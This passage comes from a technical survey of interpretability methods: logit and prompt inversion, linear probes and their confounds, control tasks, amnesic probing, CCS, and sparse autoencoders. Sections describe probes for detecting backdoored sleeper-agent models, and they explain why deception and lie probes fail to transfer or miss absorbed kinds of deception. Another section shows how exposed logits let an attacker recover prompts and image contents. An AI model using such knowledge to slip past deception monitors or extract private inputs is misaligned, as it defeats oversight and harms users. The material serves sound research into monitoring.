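$$\text{score}(t,s) = (W_Q h_t) \cdot (W_K h_s),$$

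where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's own matrices. $W_U$ does not appear in this expression, so a dark component of $h_s$ can change the score as much as any other.

Suppose a passage states that the capital of France is Lyon. At the word "Lyon", a dark component might mark the word as the answer to a question about capitals, with almost no effect on the next-word prediction. At the end of the question, a head that detects this mark would attend to "Lyon" and copy its identity to the current position, in directions with large singular values, which would raise the logit for "Lyon". Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that models route information through attention in a similar way, but they haven't traced the circuit. An MLP could also read a dark component and write its result to other directions in the residual stream at the same position.

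A decoder that only multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding would not detect the mark on "Lyon". Definitions that count effects on later words, such as the definition of the J-space (a part of activation space covered in a later section), don't exclude dark directions in this way.

### Same next token, different future

Keeping information that doesn't affect the next token can help a network predict later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and then starts over. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The observer's belief state is a probability for each of the three places in the cycle.

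After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. The 0 can't have been the random digit, because the process always emits a 0 after a random digit, and here a 1 followed. After "10", either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Seen so far | Chance that next is the fixed 0 | Chance that next is the fixed 1 | Chance that next is the random digit | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
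|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

An ideal model would assign the same next-token probabilities after all three histories, although the histories differ in what comes after that token. If the activations after "01" and "10" were also identical at every layer, the model could recover the state of the cycle at later positions only by computing it again from the original tokens.

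In general, if the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator keeps the possibilities that fit the new token, and the denominator makes them add up to one again.

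Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from two other processes and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional stream. It emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

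The second process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between activations followed the distances between belief states closely ($R^2$ of 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions only weakly ($R^2$ of 0.31), which suggests that the network stores more than its next prediction. Here the fitted map needed the activations of all layers together, because no single layer contained the full geometry, and the last layer represented it poorly. One would expect this if the network drops distinctions that the next token doesn't need before the unembedding, while later positions can still attend to the earlier layers. A decoder applied only to the final layer could therefore miss those distinctions.

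The evidence comes from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Natural language would have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could hold belief states only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformers use the geometry to update their beliefs. They cite Pepper, who found the same geometry in recurrent networks, and Pal and colleagues, who found that in language models the activations of middle layers are better than those of the last layers at predicting tokens further ahead.

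### From logits to one token

Sampling discards far more than any earlier step. One token from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, and reaches that limit only if all tokens are equally likely. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. By contrast, search can find a single input vector that makes a model reproduce 1,568 tokens.

Repeating the same prompt many times reveals more than a single answer does, because the frequencies of the answers approach the model's probabilities. Estimating a probability near one half to within a percentage point takes about 2,500 samples. A token with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to appear even once. Many companies' programming interfaces make such sampling unnecessary by returning the scores of the most likely tokens along with the text.

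These scores can contain a lot of information about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple tested three models that take both images and text. They showed each model artificial scenes with three to ten coloured objects and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from the logits for that one word. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were as follows.

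| What the probe receives | Colour of the object asked about | Size of the object asked about | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top 30 to 40 logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Top 500 to 600 logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Activation from the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

The top two logits, which belong to "yes" and "no", reveal little about the scene, but a few dozen more are enough to predict the object's colour almost as well as the best activation does. This is partly because the question often mentions the colour, but Fedzechkina and colleagues found that properties missing from the question could also be predicted, though less accurately. Information about the other objects is harder to get from the logits, though hundreds of logits contain a good deal of it. In photographs, the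 same model's top logits, about 13 for each of its layers, were enough to predict whether a person was present with 92% accuracy when the question was about something else, compared with 94% for the best activation.

The decomposition of the unembedding helps explain this. Only the dark directions have almost no effect on the logits. A component of the final activation in any other direction must change some tokens' scores, even if those tokens have no chance of being chosen. These changes are visible in a list of scores but not in a one-word answer.

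Access through a typical interface is more restricted. With only the 20 highest logits for each question, accuracy fell to 48% for colour and 67% for size, and the average error in the number of other objects rose to 1.55. These results are still clearly better than guessing. An attacker also needs labelled examples to train the probes, but in two tests about 100 questions were enough to beat chance, and gains levelled off at around 5,000. As with any probe, decoding the information doesn't show that the model used it to choose its answer.

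### From output probabilities back to the prompt

Llama-3.1-8B computes about 128,000 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, from 4,096 numbers. Anyone who has all the exact logits and knows the unembedding matrix can solve for those numbers, as long as none of the matrix's singular values is exactly zero. By the injectivity theorem, the 4,096 numbers determine the prompt. In exact arithmetic, therefore, no information about the prompt is lost until the model picks a token.

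Rounding the logits introduces errors in the recovered activation, and it affects the dark components first. In the example with three tokens, the logits were 2, −2 and 0.3. Rounded to whole numbers, they are 2, −2 and 0, and solving for the activation gives (2, 0) instead of (2, 30). The second entry is lost even though it was much larger than the first.

Researchers have therefore trained models to guess the prompt from output probabilities, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe two such attempts. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a network to turn the probabilities for a single next token into the prompt. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities at several successive steps, compressed each set to the size of the model's activations, and recovered the exact prompt more often. Neither method guarantees a correct result, and both need compute-intensive training, which SIPIT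 avoids because it works from the activations. Zhang and colleagues used the generated text alone and could reconstruct prompts only approximately.

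## Reading a chosen concept with a trained probe

To look for a particular concept in an activation, a researcher can collect examples with and without it and train a small classifier to tell their activations apart. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a direction, $b$ an offset and $p$ the estimated probability that the property holds. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per value. The procedure has four steps:

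1. Choose a property, a layer and a token position.
2. Run the model on labelled texts and save the activation from that place.
3. Find the $w$ and $b$ that predict the labels with the least error. A simpler option is the difference of means, which sets $w$ to the average activation of the "yes" texts minus that of the "no" texts.
4. Test the probe on texts left out of training, and then on texts of a different kind.

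Barez and colleagues describe a probe that passed a demanding version of step 4. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They computed a difference of means from general pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it. Less conspicuous misbehaviour could be much harder to find.

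### How a confound fools a probe

Suppose activations have only two entries. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the statement comes from an encyclopedia and −3 if it comes from a web forum. A researcher builds a dataset in which all the true statements come from the encyclopedia and all the false ones come from the forum. The average activations are (1, 3) for the true statements and (−1, −3) for the false ones, and their difference is (2, 6).

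| Statement | Activation | Reading with $w$ = (2, 6) | Reading with $w$ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, encyclopedia | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| False, encyclopedia | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |
| True, forum | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| False, forum | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |

If positive readings count as "true", the probe with $w$ = (2, 6) classifies every held-out statement from the same collection correctly. On an even mix of all four kinds, it gets half of them wrong, namely every false encyclopedia entry and every true forum post, because it mostly detects the source. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit $w$ and $b$, would give the same direction here. The errors come from the data, since the activation did contain the truth value in an easily readable form. If each source had supplied equal numbers of true and false statements, the source would have cancelled out of the difference, leaving (2,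 0), which classifies all four kinds correctly.

*Rift* (2026), a study of lying in a small Qwen model, trained probes to detect lies about one subject, such as geography. The probes then detected lies about other subjects with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. But all the subjects shared one prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognize the template.

### Control tasks

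Even with balanced data, a powerful enough probe may work out the property for itself, so its success doesn't show that the model had computed the property.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. They also trained probes to predict random labels, which they made by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. "Love" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence, for example. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus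 the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorizing. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights also improved selectivity in some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

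The control can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognize.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike the real one. In the real task, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task its random label never changes, so a probe can do no better than memorize each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits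 that describe the probe. A probe that memorizes thousands of arbitrary labels scores badly on this measure even if it is accurate.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the confound of concern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

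### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe shows only that a property can be decoded, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested which properties a model uses by removing them from its activations and measuring how much its predictions worsened. The model was BERT, a transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

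Ablating a single probe direction is often not enough to remove a concept, because other directions may carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions from the 768-dimensional activations.

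| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
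| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations damages its word predictions far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. Phrase boundaries are also easy to decode, but BERT predicts words slightly better without them. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Removing grammatical relations lowers word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but this is less impressive than it seems, because removing 738 random directions lowers it by 82.

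In these runs BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries after all. The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and it may also remove properties correlated with the intended one.

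### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

Interventions also face the problem of an overly powerful reader. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network follows a certain algorithm by looking for the algorithm's intermediate variables in the network's activations. They train an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to transform an activation so that a chosen block of entries holds one variable. They run the network on two inputs, copy the block from one transformed activation into the other, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get back an ordinary activation. The trial succeeds if the network's output then matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. In most studies $\phi$ is a rotation, so the block corresponds to a few directions in activation space.

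Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They proved that a map with a perfect success rate then exists between any algorithm and any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
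- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, $\phi$ can identify the input and write the value of the algorithm's variable into the block. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can send the result to an activation that produces the required output. The map itself then computes the algorithm, much as an overly powerful probe computes the property it is meant to detect.

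Such maps can also be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two friends find something and one gives it to the other. The model must name the recipient, and the algorithm's variable records whether the giver was the first or the second friend mentioned. With a nonlinear map, the success rate was close to 100% for Pythia language models with random weights. For the version with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. The success rate of rotations followed the model's ability much more closely.

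*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that a good explanation should not only fit but also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child uses a general method to judge whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way, then after practising with shapes and faces, the child should also manage with arrows. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models behave on variants of a task, which a lookup table would not do.

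An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. However, the reply's further claim that even multi-layer networks could not learn the maps is true of only one of the three algorithms in Sutter and colleagues' other main task. In most of their experiments, the maps did well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, so only a test on a different kind of example would reveal a failure to generalize.

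Allowing only linear maps is not a complete safeguard against spurious features. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), even rotations can fit them, for instance by using a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

### Probing for truth without labels

Probes have sometimes found correct answers that a model didn't give, as a later section covers. But training a probe for what a model represents as true requires labels, and researchers can only label what people believe is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

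For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS uses one text $x^+$ that ends with the answer "Yes" and another, $x^-$, that ends with "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimize the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

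The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. But CCS doesn't determine which of its two classes means "true", so for these figures they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

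Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that probes for properties other than truth can also minimize the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let $s$ be 1 if the property holds and 0 if not. A probe with $p(x^+) = s$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - s$ is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. Something other than the loss must therefore determine which property CCS finds, such as how prominent each one is in the activations.

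The proof doesn't establish whether a linear probe can represent such a property or whether training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character named Alice, and the probes learned her opinion. When the prompt described only her general views, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts about companies.

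CCS may depend more on its pairs of opposite answers than on its loss. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. They expect future label-free methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text believes. Labels don't remove this ambiguity, but they let a researcher notice when a probe has found Alice's opinion.

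### Do truth and deception probes transfer?

If a model represented truth along a single direction, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally don't transfer this way. They transferred only between tasks whose probe directions were similar, and most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this result, because random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance.

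*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more mixed results for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four and on some existing honesty tests. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and a type the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the examples backwards, as the encyclopedia probe did when the sources were reversed.

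A probe trained on all the types of lie together did well on all of them. The model may have a general direction for truth, but a single $w$ can also be the sum of several separate directions, each of which detects one type. So we can't tell from this result how such a probe would do on a type of lie missing from its training data.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that lie detectors in three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters did worse on new types of lies than on the types they had been trained on. More training data sometimes reduced transfer further. The paper suggests that when a system prompt includes an instruction to lie, a probe may partly detect that instruction. In the two-dimensional example, more statements from the same two sources would likewise only have reinforced the wrong direction.

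*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) provides stronger evidence that probes detect the instruction to deceive. In 29% to 41% of the dataset's "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite a prompt to deceive, so these examples may not contain any deception. The probes scored almost the same on them as on the verified cases, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.998 and 1.000 for one with 27 billion. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly on such a dataset even if it can't tell whether the model deceived anyone.

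Different models have different activation spaces, so researchers who compare models usually train a new probe for each one. They can then compare how well the probes transfer within each model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports similar patterns for Qwen models. It also finds that transfer between sycophantic lies and the five types of truth is much better in base models than in the chat models made from them. Further training apparently moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from those of the other types, so a probe that works on a base model would need new tests after the model becomes a chat model.

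Reported scores also depend on how researchers choose among probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests whether probes trained on simple true and false statements can detect deception in ten more realistic datasets. One reported score uses the best-performing probe for each dataset. This shows how much a well-matched probe could achieve, but someone monitoring a model in use would have to choose a probe before knowing what kind of lie to expect.

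## Splitting an activation into learned features

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues recount that researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first looked for features meaning "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the network represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe also needs a new labelled dataset for every concept.

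Alternatively, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. The method assumes superposition, with only a few features active at a time.

### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes a strength $a_i$ for each feature from the activation $h$, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $f_i$ in those strengths to rebuild the activation:

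$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i a_i f_i.$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $f_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to minimize the average over many activations of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert f_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many features at once. Without the factor $\lVert f_i \rVert$, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

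The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too low, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 1. If the SAE assigns it a strength of $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it assigns 0.9. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of activations, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold, set values below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

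The pentagon code, with five features in two dimensions, gives a very small example of an SAE. Let each $e_i$ be the unit vector in feature $i$'s direction, let each $f_i$ point the same way with length 1.45, and let every $b_i$ be −0.31. When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the activation's dot product with $e_1$ is 1.00, and its dot products with the other $e_i$ are at most 0.31. Adding the offset and applying the ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. The decoder multiplies $f_1$ by 0.69, which gives a vector of length 1 in feature 1's direction and so recovers the original activation, up to rounding.

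### From a vector to a label

The best-known feature comes from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. For a token in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the process goes as follows:

1. Save the activation at that token from the model's middle layer.
2. Run the encoder of the largest SAE. Among the few features with a strength above zero is number 31,164,353.
3. Collect the texts that activate this feature most strongly. Almost all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggests a label.
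4. Test the label on more texts. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well, while weak ones often came from other bridges and landmarks.
5. Change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

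For the last step, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out a method that changes one strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ and then adds back the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$. This simplifies to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - a_i) f_i,$$

so everything else in the activation stays as it was. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That is good evidence for the label but, as with any steering at such strengths, weaker evidence about the feature's normal role.

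### Claude 3 Sonnet and what followed

Before this study, the same group had applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. The study produced three dictionaries (sets of learned directions) for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million directions. Many of the features were quite abstract. One was active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other errors in several programming languages, but not on misspelled English. Raising its strength made the model invent an error message for correct code. Another was active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers activated it on a function that multiplies, the model gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2.

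Most of these features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. For a few concepts, the researchers also computed a difference of means from the handful of examples they had used to find the feature. They couldn't interpret the directions this produced, and most of the directions failed to steer the model, but the researchers had used very few examples for a probe.

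Others soon trained SAEs on more models. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, as well as Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Many later tests of SAEs use Gemma Scope.

### Features that split, absorb one another or change their meaning

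The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of features for a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary, so an SAE's features aren't a fixed list of the model's own units.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting with simple concepts such as "this token starts with L". The researchers trained a probe on the single most useful SAE feature, then on the best two, and so on. The probe's score rose sharply with the second feature for L, which indicates that the concept had split, but hardly changed for N.

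Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are on at the token "lion". Using two features adds $2\lambda$ to the L1 penalty. The sum of the two directions has length 1.41, so a single "lion" feature pointing along it adds only $1.41\lambda$ and rebuilds the activation equally well. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion", even though it activates on most other words that start with L. Someone monitoring a general deception feature could likewise miss any kind of deception that had its own feature. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so a larger dictionary can make this problem worse.

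One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct activations without the specific features, so training favors keeping the general ones active.

Many SAEs also learn some features that are dense rather than sparse, and are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers suspected a flaw in training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by these dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, but removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations themselves.

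But a frequent feature may have no fixed label. Sun and colleagues found pairs of features that seemed to follow whatever the current text was about. In one text a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. They steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model to judge which side each continuation matched. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A label inferred from such a feature's top texts would be misleading.

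### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, is partly systematic, so it matters more than random noise would. Shrinkage leaves part of every active feature in the error. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error also contains that feature's whole contribution whenever it is active, unless other features happen to cover it.

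The missing features are mostly rare ones, because the SAE's loss is an average over the training text. If a feature is on at a fraction $p$ of tokens and lowers the loss by $g$ each time, it lowers the average loss by only $pg$. When the dictionary is limited, adding a feature for a finer variant of a common concept therefore lowers the average loss more than adding one for a rare concept. If a concept never occurs in the training text, $p$ is zero, and learning a feature for it does not lower the training loss.

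Templeton and colleagues found this pattern for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so that frequency was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion such features to have the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

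Sometimes a concept has no feature of its own, but several features together identify it. For example, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" jointly identify New York City. An investigator who reads only the feature labels could easily overlook such a concept, and SAEs missed the key concept in an audit covered later.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could recover the true features of artificial activations. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and switched on 20 at a time on average, some much more often than others. Four types of SAE, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity, explained 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them ones that were switched on often. The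 fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

This test is severe because, by the square-root law for interference, 20 active features in 100 dimensions give a typical interference of 0.45, compared with 0.27 for 300 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But the difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally frequent. In the same setting, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about two thirds of the variance, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

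### One step is not enough to find the best code

An SAE can learn the right feature directions and still compute the wrong strengths. O'Neill and colleagues proved that no encoder with one linear map and one simple nonlinearity can recover every sparse code, even when compressed sensing guarantees that an optimization procedure could. They call the difference the amortization gap.

The pentagon shows why. Directions 2 and 5 add up to 0.618 times direction 1. To read feature 1 correctly at every strength, an encoder needs an offset of zero and weights whose dot product with direction 1 is 1. The weights' dot products with directions 2 and 5 then add up to 0.618, so at least one is 0.309 or more, and the encoder reports feature 1 when only that neighbour is on. A negative offset can remove this false reading, but then the encoder gets the strengths wrong. The small SAE above reads feature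 1 as 0.28 when its strength is 0.5, and reads neighbouring features 1 and 2 as 1.45 each when both are on at strength 1. A procedure that finds the non-negative strengths with the smallest sum that reproduce the activation gets all these cases right.

O'Neill and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the directions and the strengths, the strengths recovered by an optimization procedure correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's did. They then tried an encoder with an extra hidden layer on GPT-2 activations. A language model wrote a label for each feature and used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The median prediction score was 0.83 for the extra-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE.

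It is unclear how much of this improvement came from closing the gap, since the optimization procedure also scored only about 0.6 on GPT-2, though the researchers had not tuned it well. The comparison left out newer SAE types such as top-k. A stronger encoder also raises the same concern as a powerful probe, because it might compute properties that the model never uses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

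### Comparisons with simpler methods

If someone already knows which concept to detect or control, they can use much simpler methods than an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with such methods on two Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, and a language model wrote examples of each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as text that used the same word in another sense.

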